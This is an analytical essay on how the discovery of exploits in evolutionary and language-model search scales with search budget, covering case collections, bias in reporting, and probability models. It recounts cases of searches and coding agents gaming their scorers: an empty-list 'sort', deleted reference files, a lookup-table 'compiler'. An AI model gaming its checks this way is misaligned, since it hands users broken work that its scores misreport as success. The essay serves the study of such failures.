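# Measuring how exploit discovery scales with evolutionary search budget

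## Evolutionary search, exploits and search budget

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that find good designs through repeated selection and variation. A program generates a batch of candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps the better ones and makes altered copies of them. It then repeats the process, often thousands of times. Engineers have used evolutionary search to design lens systems and robot controllers and to repair faulty software. In newer systems, a language model writes the altered copies.

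Evolutionary search selects candidates by their proxy score, which is usually an imperfect measure of the true objective, meaning what the designer wanted. So a search sometimes finds an exploit, which is a candidate that gets a high proxy score through a flaw in the scoring program or the simulation, without achieving the true objective.

If a flaw stays the same and the search can reach it, the share of runs that have produced at least one exploit can only rise or stay level as the runs go on, because nothing later in a run can undo an earlier discovery. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, track each run by its running best, the maximum of all scores so far, which cannot fall for the same reason. A rising curve of cumulative discovery therefore follows from how discoveries are counted and tells us little about evolution.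 Studies need to measure how fast the curve rises (which depends on how rare the exploit is and how the search moves), whether exploits crowd out legitimate solutions, and whether larger searches produce worse exploits.

The arithmetic applies only to a single run that continues for longer against an unchanged scorer. A search with a population of 1,000 is not a continuation of one with a population of 100, so the arithmetic does not apply when one replaces the other. If a researcher starts a fresh batch of runs at each budget, luck alone can make the measured curve dip.

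### One generation, step by step

GenProg uses this evolutionary loop to repair faulty programs. A user supplies a buggy program and a set of tests. GenProg makes a population of altered copies of the program, and each generation then goes as follows.

1. Score: run every candidate on the tests and count how many it passes. Biologists' vocabulary has stuck here, and researchers call the scoring rule a fitness function.
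2. Select: choose parents by score. The more tests a candidate passes, the more offspring it is likely to have.
3. Vary: copy the parents and make small random changes to the copies. Many systems also splice two parents together.
4. Repeat with the new population, until some candidate passes every test or the budget runs out.

This loop doesn't use the true objective, so if a genuine repair and a fake one get the same test score, they are equally likely to be selected.

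MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in sorted order. Weimer (2013) reported in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that GenProg's fix was to always output nothing. An empty list has no two items out of order, so the program passed. The original program had sorted correctly some of the time, so the "repair" made the software worse while raising its score to the maximum. More tests produced a better repair.

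*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of such cases and observes that using a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. If the loophole is simpler, the search may well find it early, and a study that looks only at large budgets will miss the range where discovery rises with budget.

### What a budget consists of

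Three numbers fix the size of a run. G is the number of generations and N is the population size. The third, r, is the number of trials per candidate, for scorers whose result varies from one try to the next (a simulated robot that starts from a random position, say). An evaluation is one scoring of one candidate, however many trials go into it. If every candidate gets a fresh score in every generation, then

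evaluations = N × G

simulations = N × G × r

The same number of simulations can pay for very different searches:

| Population N | Generations G | Trials r | Evaluations | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

A population of 100 evolved over 1,000 generations goes through 999 rounds of alteration after its opening batch, while a population of 1,000 evolved over 100 generations goes through only 99. The larger population therefore cannot reach an exploit that needs 300 small changes, one per generation. It has the advantage if an exploit needs no build-up and appears in one of every 5,000 random candidates. The chance that the opening batch contains such an exploit is 18 percent for the larger population and 2 percent for the smaller one.

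This trade-off also appears in searches for legitimate solutions. In *The Effects of Population Size on the Performance of BEAGLE*, Haut, Basin and colleagues (2026) tested how well their system recovered known physics formulas from data with populations from 100 to 100 million. Each run lasted 15 minutes, enough for about 600 million evaluations, and over most of that range, ten times the population meant a tenth of the generations. The search recovered one formula consistently only with populations of 5 and 10 million. It recovered another often with a population of 1,000 and rarely with larger ones. Across seven formulas, with 30 runs of each, the search succeeded in 93 of 210 runs at a population of 1,000, 69 at 100,000 and 112 at 10 million. The team was not looking for exploits, but selection favors an exploit as much as a legitimate solution with the same score, so I see no reason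 to expect exploit discovery to be less sensitive to how the budget is split between population and generations.

*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (Hernandez, Saini and Moore, 2024) held the budget fixed and varied the population from 50 to 5,000. Lexicase selection picks parents by going through the test cases in random order and keeping the best candidates on each. Small populations climbed further on a smooth slope. Large populations kept more specialists, which are candidates that do well on one test and badly on others, so they might also hold several different exploits at once. The paper's budget figure needs care in comparisons because it counts each test case as a separate evaluation. With 100 test cases per candidate, its 1.5 billion evaluations amount to 15 million scorings of a candidate.

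Repeated trials use up the same simulation budget as the search itself. With N candidates per generation and r trials per candidate, a budget of B simulations allows at most B / (N × r) generations (*Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, 2026). Averaging r independent trials reduces the random error in a score by a factor of √r, but adding trials can also slow the search. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) proved for a simple algorithm on a noisy test problem that increasing the number of trials first reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial, but increasing it further makes the running time exponential again.

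Averaging over repeated trials filters out candidates that scored well by luck, but not candidates that reliably exploit a flaw in the test. The empty list, for example, passes the sorting test on every trial.

Evaluations also differ in how many tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) they use. When a model writes the candidates, its prompt includes the current program and part of the archive of earlier ones, and both grow during the run. Oved and colleagues measured averages of 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per candidate, depending on the task and the method. On one task, one method used 1.9 times as many tokens as another for the same number of candidates.

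Finally, a researcher can use the budget to repeat the whole search. Forty runs of 200 evaluations use the same budget as one run of 8,000, but they give forty independent observations instead of one, because candidates within a single run descend from one another.

### Exploits, overfitting and inability

Most studies detect problems by finding candidates that score well on the proxy but poorly on the true objective. Exploits cause this gap, but so do overfitting and inability, neither of which involves a loophole.

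Overfitting is gradual adaptation to incidental features of the scoring conditions. Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016), in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, observed it in software for robot swarms. Past a certain point, running the design process longer improved the swarm's performance in simulation but worsened it in reality. Hasselmann and colleagues (2021) later found that overfitting is the main reason evolved swarms that do well in simulation often fail with real robots. An engineer cannot fix overfitting by patching one line of the simulator, because no single line causes it.

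In cases of inability, the search has not found anything that does the whole task, and the proxy measures only part of it. For example, a sorting program that works on short lists but fails on long ones will pass a set of tests that contains only short lists.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking, the usual name in AI research for exploiting a score, but its measure may also count poor engineering. It gave coding agents visible tests that check a program's features one at a time, then ran held-out tests that combine those features, and used the difference in pass rates as the measure. One program, a 2,900-line "compiler" that is really a lookup table of the test inputs, is clearly an exploit. Other programs had features that worked individually but failed to share data with each other, which may just be poor engineering. Weaker models also had larger gaps,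 which is consistent with inability causing a good part of them.

Changing the scoring and retesting the same candidate can distinguish exploits from overfitting and lack of ability. If the suspected flaw is repaired, an exploit's score collapses. Under fresh conditions of the same kind, such as new starting positions for the robots, an overfitted candidate loses part of its score, though no single repair would account for the loss. A merely incapable candidate does about as well on fresh easy cases as on the old ones but fails on harder ones. The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. The lookup table would also fail on fresh inputs, but it counts as an exploit because it relies on a flaw one can name, the tests' reuse of the same inputs.

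As the search budget grows, the average gap could stay flat even while exploits become steadily more common, because it combines the effects of inability, overfitting and exploits. More search should reduce some inability, while overfitting builds up slowly and an exploit can appear suddenly.

### Four quantities

"More exploits" can mean several things, and a study ought to say which one it counted.

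The share of runs with an exploit is the fraction of runs in which at least one exploit has appeared by a given budget. This measure is cumulative, so it cannot fall as the runs continue.

The share of winners that are exploits counts only the candidate with the highest proxy score in each run. It is closer to what users care about, since they use the winner. It can fall as the search budget grows, because a legitimate solution may eventually score higher than an exploit.

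The number of distinct exploits is the number of different flaws used, however many programs use each one. In one run that Oved and colleagues audited, the 69 top-ranked programs all used the same exploit, so they count as one distinct exploit that spread widely. The chance of discovering an exploit can differ greatly from the chance of reusing it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language-model agents played series of text games containing a hack. They often needed several games to find it, but after using it once they almost always used it again.

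Severity is how far the true objective falls short of what the proxy score suggests. The empty list is a total failure. GenProg's repair of a small web server was a milder one. Weimer recounts that it closed a security hole by removing the feature that let users send data to the server, but the server could still deliver pages. Measuring severity as a difference requires the proxy and the true objective to share a scale. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the gap changes with the proxy's units, so gaps from unrelated benchmarks are not comparable without calibration. An exploit can also raise the score without changing the quality of the work.

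These quantities need not rise and fall together. The table below uses invented figures for 100 runs, each with a population of 100, measured at three points during the same runs. The proxy score and true objective are both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Evaluations per run | Runs with an exploit so far | Winners that are exploits | Distinct exploits so far, all runs | Mean severity of exploit winners |
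|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 70 | 25 | 9 | 30 |

An ordinary search can produce these numbers. Suppose a crude exploit turns up early, scores 60 and does no useful work, for a severity of 60. Later, some runs find a subtler exploit that scores 90 and does 60 points' worth of real work, for a severity of 30. At 10,000 evaluations, each kind accounts for 20 of the 40 exploit wins, so the mean severity is 45. By 100,000 evaluations, honest solutions that score 95 have overtaken the exploits in many runs. The 25 exploits still winning are all of the subtler kind, so the mean falls to 30.

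The share of runs with exploits more than triples while severity halves, so a paper that reported only one of these measures would give a misleading picture of the trend. If honest winners have no shortfall, the average shortfall over all 100 winners rises from 10.8 to 18 and then falls to 7.5, so a user would be worst off at the middle budget.

A different scorer could produce a very different pattern. The empty list gets a full score, and GenProg stops at the first program that passes every test. In that setting, an exploit wins as soon as it appears, no honest solution can overtake it, and the share of winners that are exploits cannot fall.

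## What collections of reported cases can and cannot show

Much of the best-known evidence about exploits comes from collections of cases that practitioners remembered and chose to report. Readers cannot tell from these collections whether exploits become more common as search budgets grow unless they know how the cases were selected.

### How two collections came about

The collection by Lehman and colleagues was, as far as they knew, the first of its kind. They sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of digital evolution, the field that runs evolution inside computers, and received 90 submissions. They chose 32 as a "greatest hits" selection, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. They also checked the facts and made everyone behind a chosen story a co-author. The journal version appeared in *Artificial Life* in 2020.

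The paper gives no explicit rule for choosing among the submissions. The stories all involve surprise, which the paper defines as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. Surprise therefore depends on the experimenter as much as on the search. If a researcher foresees a loophole and closes it in advance, the search produces no story to report. According to the paper, experienced researchers also develop better intuitions about evolution, so an exploit that surprises a student may be routine to the supervisor.

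The stories fall into four groups: misspecified scoring rules, bugs in software or hardware, legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and results that resemble biology. Only the first two groups are about exploits, and they account for 11 of the paper's 27 story headings. Even in those groups, some stories describe legitimate solutions. In one, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it could not open or close, and the search found a way of hitting a box that forced the gripper open. The arm then actually carried the box around, which is what its score rewarded. Neither the 90 submissions nor the 32 anecdotes are therefore a count of exploits.

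Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, keeps a public list of examples of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behavior that literally meets an objective without producing the intended outcome. The list covers evolutionary search and other kinds of machine learning. It opened in April 2018 with 30 examples merged from several earlier lists, including the one by Lehman and colleagues, and readers later added 20 more through a public form. Because it draws on Lehman and colleagues' list, the two collections are not independent evidence. Krakovna checks each submission against the definition, accepting clear hacks and leaving out solutions that are merely poor. This removes the mild cases, so the list cannot be used to estimate how severe a typical exploit is.

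### Looking for the budgets

Relating exploits to search budget requires knowing, for each case, how large the runs were, how many there were and how many contained the exploit. The stories rarely include all three. The clearest run-level frequency in the collection comes from a story without an exploit, an experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues in which about half of the replicate populations evolved a difficult logic function. Lenski's team knew the fraction because it had set up the replicates to study how complex functions evolve, something researchers can't do for an exploit they don't yet know about.

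The budgets behind three of the exploit stories are as follows.

| Case | Population | Generations | Runs | Runs with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert, blinking platforms | 798 | up to thousands | 3 at the main setting | 1 |
| Aircraft braking, force overflow | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | no count |
| Virtual creatures, faulty physics | usually 300 | 50 to 100 | "many" | no count |

Q*bert is an old Atari game in which the player hops between platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play it. This method makes many randomly altered copies of one network, scores each copy in one game, and averages the best copies to get the next network. One of the resulting networks completes the first level and then hops around, apparently at random. The game fails to move on to the second level, the platforms blink,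 and the score climbs to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at about 24,000.

This case does include the total number of runs. For their main comparison, Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three runs and tested each final network in 30 games. The mean scores were about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100, and only the highest is in the range that the bug produces. At a checkpoint no more than a fifth of the way through training, the means were 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850. So the exploit shows up in none of the three runs at the smaller budget and in one of the three at the larger.

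An increase from none of three runs to one of three looks like a rise with budget, but three runs can hardly support that conclusion. The exact 95 percent confidence interval is 0 to 71 percent for none in three and 1 to 91 percent for one in three. Both counts also come from the same three runs, so the cumulative number of runs with an exploit could not have fallen. Each test covers only the averaged network at that moment, so one of the 798 copies could have triggered the bug during the first hour without leaving any trace in that network.

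It is unclear whether three is the right denominator. The team had first tried six settings for the number of copies to average, with three runs each, and picked the main setting after seeing the results. The paper doesn't report how many of those 18 Q*bert runs found the exploit. Three further runs with a rival evolution strategy ended with mean scores of 12,775 or less. Depending on which runs one includes, the exploit appeared in 1 run of 3, at least 1 of 18, or at least 1 of 21.

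The paper also reveals a discrepancy between the two accounts of another Q*bert trick, in which the network repeatedly lures an enemy into a fatal jump off the platform. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the player loses a life each time but earns enough points for an extra life by killing the enemy. Lehman and colleagues say that a known bug stops the game from counting the lost life. So the network either follows the game's scoring rules in an unexpected way or exploits a fault in them. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-authored both papers, so even first-hand accounts and fact-checking did not prevent the discrepancy.

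The aircraft case involved many runs, but there is no count of exploits. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop a landing aircraft with a cable. He expected the search to need many generations, but it almost immediately produced near-perfect solutions. They created a force so large that its value overflowed to zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing.

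Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, gives the budget for 400 runs on this problem, 25 for each of 16 combinations of settings. He kept the best program from every run and tested it on 10,000 simulated landings, looking for failures such as overrunning the runway or braking too hard for the pilot. These tests could not have counted the exploit. If the overflow was still in the simulator, a program that used it would have passed the force-limit checks, because the same simulator produced the test results. If Feldt had already repaired the overflow, no program could have used it. The story may also come from a different batch of runs, because the collection cites Feldt (1998) for it, and that paper describes 80 programs.

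A reported budget may also come from different runs than the exploit, as seems likely for Karl Sims's virtual creatures. In 1994 Sims bred these simulated bodies, built from blocks, to swim, walk and jump. Some swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very fast, which made errors build up in the simulator's crude motion calculations. The system Sims eventually published used a more accurate method, which adjusts its time step to keep the error small. The budget in the table therefore most likely describes runs he made after the fix. Lehman and colleagues give no figures for the runs with the twitching swimmers.

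### From exploit to report

An exploit has to pass several filters before it reaches a collection, and the stories themselves show how each one works.

A collection of reported cases includes only exploits that somebody noticed. The record-breaking Q*bert network scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. At that rate, a researcher who watched two games would have had a 54 percent chance of seeing nothing odd. In Peter Krcah's experiments with jumping creatures, some scores improved nearly tenfold. He had to watch the creatures to see that they were tall poles that toppled head first, which swung their feet high into the air. A researcher will look into a tenfold gain but might mistake a 10 percent gain from an exploit for ordinary progress.

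The researcher also has to understand what happened. Babak Hodjat's team suspected an exploit when evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to do their task, but testing them on every possible case showed that they were correct. A researcher could just as well make the opposite mistake and record an exploit as a success.

Someone also has to remember an exploit for it to enter a collection. Lehman and colleagues collected several stories that were more than twenty years old, and they accept that others have been lost as researchers retired.

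People also report an exploit only if it seems worth telling. As a master's student, Antoine Frénoy noticed that some simulated populations kept a costly gene they should have lost. He took this for an uninteresting artifact of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting recognized it as a phenomenon known from nature. His finding wasn't an exploit, but an exploit can be dismissed the same way.

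Finally, someone has to report the exploit even after the experiment has been corrected. Researchers usually fix the bug, restart the search and publish the final experiments as if they had done no others. Lehman and colleagues add that reviewers often penalize papers that depart from this convention.

If each run yields at most one report, the expected number of reports is

reports = runs × exploit probability × reporting probability

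Here the exploit probability is the chance that a run contains an exploit, and the reporting probability is the chance that such an exploit is included in the collection. Because an exploit must pass every filter, the reporting probability is the product of the filters' pass rates. If each of the five filters lets through 60 percent of what reaches it, 8 percent of exploits get reported. If each lets through 80 percent, 33 percent do. Somewhat closer attention at every step can therefore quadruple the number of reports without any change in the search.

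Suppose, to use invented figures, that researchers did 10,000 small runs and 1,000 large ones, and that a collection contains 10 reports from each group.

| Runs | Exploit probability | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 small | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 large | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 large | 1% | 100% | 10 |

If 1 percent of small runs contain an exploit, the reports from large runs are consistent with either a tenfold rise in the exploit probability or no rise. They would also be consistent with a fall if half of the small runs contained an exploit. The small runs would still yield 10 reports if people reported one in 500 of those runs.

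Reports set a lower bound on the exploit probability but no upper bound. The reporting probability cannot exceed 100 percent, so the exploit probability must be at least the number of reports divided by the number of runs, give or take chance. In this example, the lower bound is 0.1 percent for small runs and 1 percent for large ones. For real collections, even the lower bound cannot be calculated, because nobody knows how many runs the field has done at any budget.

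The trend would be recoverable if the reporting probability were the same at every budget, since it would cancel out in comparisons of reports per run, but that seems unlikely. A large run takes a lot of compute and more people look at its result, but it also produces far more candidates than anyone can inspect. Surprise also affects what gets reported. Feldt became suspicious because near-perfect solutions arrived almost at once. If the same overflow had turned up after 150 generations of steady improvement, it might have looked like the legitimate result of a long search. Collections of reported cases may therefore contain too many exploits that a search finds early.

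Publicity also affects how likely an exploit is to be reported. A commenter in the online discussion *Specification gaming examples in AI* wrote that recent attention had brought Krakovna's list a number of new submissions. Computing budgets have also grown over the years, so the number of reported exploits could rise with budget because of publicity alone.

### The same problem in drug safety

Drug regulators have long dealt with reports of this kind. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, collects reports of suspected side effects and medication errors in a database called FAERS. It states that nobody can use these data to calculate how often a side effect occurs among patients. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* repeats this warning, and in a set of slides the FDA tells readers not to judge how likely a side effect is from the number of reports. The FDA does not receive a report for every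 event, and publicity and the time a drug has been on the market influence whether people report one. A patient and a manufacturer sometimes report the same event separately. The FDA also does not require proof that the drug caused the event.

Each of these problems has a counterpart in exploit collections. For instance, the blinking-platforms exploit in Q*bert appears in both Krakovna's list and the one by Lehman and colleagues, so adding the two lists together would count it twice. The two accounts of the enemy-luring trick show how hard it can be to establish the cause from a short report.

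The drug data are better in one respect, because researchers can use prescription counts to estimate roughly how many people took a drug, and evolutionary search has no equivalent count. They can then calculate reports per prescription, although they acknowledge that this differs from incidence.

### What the stories do establish

The collections show that exploits occur in very different systems: program repair, simulated robots, game-playing networks, models of molecules and populations of self-copying programs.

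The collections also show that the same types of flaw recur. One is a scorer that measures a by-product of the goal. Sims rewarded speed over the ground and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Krcah, using a different simulator, rewarded height and got static towers and then the toppling poles. Numerical shortcuts are another. Besides the twitching swimmers and the braking overflow, Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots that shrank to a few cells, which made the simulator take coarser time steps. The robots then sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out with enough force to move them along.

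Predictable test conditions also cause problems. In one experiment on learning, food and poison always alternated, so the best networks ignored what was in front of them and switched between eating and not eating. Charles Ofria tested digital organisms in a separate environment to remove any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The inputs in that environment never changed, and organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves whenever they received those inputs.

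In several of these cases, new exploits appeared after the first was repaired. Ofria randomized the inputs, and organisms evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, which gave them a chance of getting past the test. William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists who had supplied the energy model corrected it, but the next results broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. A scorer can evidently contain several exploits, and the number found depends on how many rounds of repair the researchers are willing to go through, as well as on the search budget.

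Some exploits need only a modest budget. Feldt's appeared almost immediately, and another appeared after several generations of a program-repair experiment. That experiment scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scorer then gave every candidate a perfect score. Counting high scores can therefore overstate the number of exploits, since only one of these candidates contained the exploit. Early cases like these show that a small search is not necessarily safe, but they do not show that small searches find exploits as often as large ones.

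The collections cannot establish rates, trends with budget or typical severity. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the diversity and abundance of their examples that surprise in digital evolution is common. The diversity is good evidence that many systems can produce surprises, but the abundance is weaker evidence because 90 submissions could come from 900 runs or from 9 million. Their remark that experienced researchers all know the phenomenon is a better argument, but a researcher may do thousands of runs in a career, so all of them could have seen a surprise even if few runs produce one.

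They also suggest that surprise "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems." Their evidence cannot test this, because a call for surprising stories could not have found a complex evolving system that never surprised anyone. A defender could also dismiss any unsurprising system as too simple to count as complex. The authors do give a theoretical reason to expect surprises: for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. That explains why surprises are possible, but a program can be unpredictable in principle and still do nothing remarkable in practice. Even if surprise were universal, it would not follow that exploits are, because the surprises in the collection include elegant solutions and parallels with biology.

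These limits don't undermine the collection's purpose, which was to preserve stories that the field had passed on by word of mouth, not to estimate rates. A single run can prove that an exploit exists, as it did for the Q*bert bug, which had gone unnoticed through decades of play. The collection's practical advice, such as regularly watching what simulated solutions do, is sound even if exploits are rare, because watching takes little effort. Krakovna's list has a similar use. A list of 50 loopholes makes it harder to believe that a designer would have foreseen them all, even if each one looks easy to close once somebody has pointed it out.

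Lehman and colleagues propose a survey to measure how often researchers experience surprise, and they note that it too would depend on self-reports. Using researchers as the denominator would be better than having none, but the answers could easily mislead. Someone who does 1,000 independent runs, each with a 0.5 percent chance of an exploit, has a 99 percent chance of meeting at least one. If every researcher did that many runs, almost all of them could truthfully report an exploit even though about 199 of every 200 runs contained none. Measuring the share of runs with exploits requires records of the uneventful runs too, which some recent audits of logged runs include.

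## What probability theory predicts as the budget grows

Simple probability models predict discovery curves from stated assumptions, and researchers can compare these with measured curves. The simplest model treats a search as a series of independent draws, in which each evaluation scores a fresh random candidate. Evolution builds new candidates from old ones, so its draws are not independent. The model does fit best-of-n sampling, a method people often use with language models, in which they sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Independent draws are also the baseline for judging what inheritance and selection add.

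### One exploit

Suppose that every evaluation has the same chance f of producing a particular exploit. All n evaluations miss it with probability (1 − f)^n, so

P(found by n) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 0.001, the chance of finding the exploit is 10 percent after 100 evaluations, 63 percent after 1,000 and 99.995 percent after 10,000. While n is well below 1/f, the chance is close to n × f, so doubling the budget roughly doubles it. The chance reaches 95 percent at n = 3/f, which is 3,000 evaluations in this example. Most of the rise happens between 100 and 3,000 evaluations, so a researcher who compared only budgets of 10,000 and 100,000 would see almost no change.

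The formula also shows that finding no exploit in a small search is weak evidence that a larger search will find none. If f equals 3/n, there is about a 5 percent chance that n independent evaluations all miss the exploit. So a researcher who sees no exploit in 10,000 evaluations can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only values of f above about 0.0003. If f were a hundred times smaller than that, a search of a million evaluations would still have about a 95 percent chance of finding the exploit.

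The shape of the curve depends on f being the same for every scorer, but f varies among real scorers. If f is 0.01 for half of them and 0.0001 for the other half, the share of runs that find an exploit is 32 percent at 100 evaluations, 55 percent at 1,000 and 82 percent at 10,000. This pooled curve climbs more gradually than the curve for either kind of scorer. If 30 percent of scorers have no flaw that the search can reach, the pooled curve levels off at 70 percent.

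### What the search returns

A search may find an exploit but not return it, depending on the selection rule. Suppose each evaluation also has a chance c of producing an honest solution that the scorer accepts.

A search that stops at the first accepted candidate, as GenProg does, has probability f + c of stopping at each evaluation it reaches. The accepted candidate is an exploit with probability f / (f + c). This probability doesn't depend on the number of earlier evaluations, so a larger budget makes the search more likely to accept a candidate but doesn't change the share of exploits among accepted candidates.

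If exploits outscore honest solutions, a search that spends its whole budget and keeps the top-scoring candidate returns an exploit with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n, because finding one exploit is enough. If honest solutions outscore exploits, it returns an exploit only when it has found an exploit and no honest solution, which has probability (1 − c)^n − (1 − c − f)^n.

With f = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the results are:

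| Evaluations | Stops at first accepted: exploits among accepted results | Keeps top score, exploits score higher: runs returning an exploit | Keeps top score, honest work scores higher: runs returning an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 63% | under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 9% | over 99.9% | practically none |

The candidates come from the same source in every column. The share of winners that are exploits still varies: it stays flat, climbs towards 100 percent, or peaks at about 95 evaluations and then falls towards zero, depending on the selection rule and on which kind of solution scores higher. A trend measured under one rule therefore may not hold under another.

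Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the stop-at-first rule in language models that write code. Each model wrote programs until one passed the unit tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. The team then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of hidden tests and counted any program that failed as a false positive. More attempts cannot reduce the chance that an accepted program is a false positive, so accuracy has a ceiling at any budget. For several models weaker than GPT-4o, this ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

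Yet when Stroebl and colleagues pooled their tasks, the false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts, which they attribute to differences in task difficulty. Easy tasks finish within a few attempts, so the programs accepted later come mostly from hard tasks, where false positives are more common. For example, suppose there are 50 easy tasks, where each attempt has a 49 percent chance of a genuine pass and a 1 percent chance of a false one, and 50 hard tasks, where each attempt has a 1 percent chance of either. After one attempt per task, about 4 percent of accepted programs are false positives. After up to 100 attempts, 24 percent are, even though the odds on each task haven't changed. A study of exploits should compare budgets task by task to avoid mistaking this effect for a change in the search.

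The rising rate matters if false positives do harm. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a false positive at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even with free computing. The rate rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models, and the team could not explain the difference.

Few of these false positives seem to be exploits in the strict sense. In a random sample of ten, the team found recurring logical errors, unhandled edge cases and slow code, which are closer to failures of ability than to exploits. The formula f / (f + c) applies equally to any defect the tests miss.

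### Exploits of unequal rarity

A scorer can have several flaws, some much harder to hit than others. If exploit i has chance p_i per evaluation, the expected number of distinct exploits found is the sum of the separate discovery chances:

expected distinct exploits = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Suppose there are five exploits, and the chances of finding them in any one evaluation are one in 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. The expected number found is 0.7 after 100 evaluations, 1.7 after 1,000, 2.7 after 10,000, 3.7 after 100,000 and 4.6 after a million. Each tenfold increase in budget adds about one exploit.

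This steady rise comes from the even spacing of the chances. If all five exploits instead had a one in 10,000 chance of being found per evaluation, the expected number found would be 0.05 at 100 evaluations, 0.5 at 1,000, 3.2 at 10,000 and 5 at 100,000. The model does not imply that rarer exploits are more severe, which would need separate evidence.

In practice nobody knows the chances in advance, but the finds themselves contain information about what remains. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied a method from ecology to software testing, treating kinds of program behavior as species and test inputs as sampled animals. The method uses the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes:

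chance that the next evaluation shows something new ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

If each evaluation finds an exploit with probability p, the exploit turns up exactly once in n evaluations with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). Dividing by n gives almost exactly p × (1 − p)^n, the probability that n evaluations miss the exploit and the next one finds it. Summing over all exploits shows that the number seen exactly once, divided by n, estimates the expected number of new exploits in the next evaluation. This estimate doesn't require knowing any exploit's p.

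*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses a version that counts only "interesting" items, which suits a search where most candidates are ordinary. Suppose 10,000 independent evaluations produce exploit A 96 times, B 12 times, and C and D once each. The estimated chance that the next evaluation produces a new exploit is 2/10,000, so the expected wait is 5,000 evaluations. The evaluations produced exploits 110 times in total, so the chance that the next exploit found is a new one is about 2/110, or 2 percent.

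An estimate based on two exploits seen once each is imprecise, since another 10,000 evaluations could easily have given none or four. A better method wouldn't fully solve this. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about how the chances vary, no estimator of the unseen probability is reliably accurate in relative terms. For rare exploits, relative accuracy is what matters, because a tenfold error in a tiny chance means a tenfold error in the expected wait.

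If no exploit has appeared, counting exploits seen once gives an estimate of zero, which is far too reassuring. Böhme instead counts every kind of behavior seen exactly once. Any undiscovered error is an undiscovered behavior, so the estimated chance of seeing a new behavior is an upper bound on the chance of seeing an error. The bound holds only for errors that the tester's tools would recognize.

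### How far the winner falls short

In this model of severity, each candidate has a true value V, an error X, and a proxy score V + X. The search draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Severity is that candidate's error X.

Suppose V and X are independent standard normal variables. The highest of n standard normal draws averages 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.85 for n = 10,000. The proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's proxy score averages 3.55 for n = 100 and 5.45 for n = 10,000. The true value and the error contribute equally, so each averages 1.8 and 2.7 respectively. Severity grows with the budget, but so does the winner's average true value, so the user still gains from every increase.

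*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, when errors are independent and normal, the true value's share of the proxy gain equals its share of the total variance. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, a quarter of the gain is real. The real part shrinks as the error's variance grows, but it never turns negative.

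The outcome changes if large errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a heavy-tailed error can wipe out the true gain. Their theorem considers all candidates with a proxy score of at least t and lets t rise, much as the winning score rises with n. It has these conditions:

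- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.
- V has a much lighter tail than X. Precisely, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

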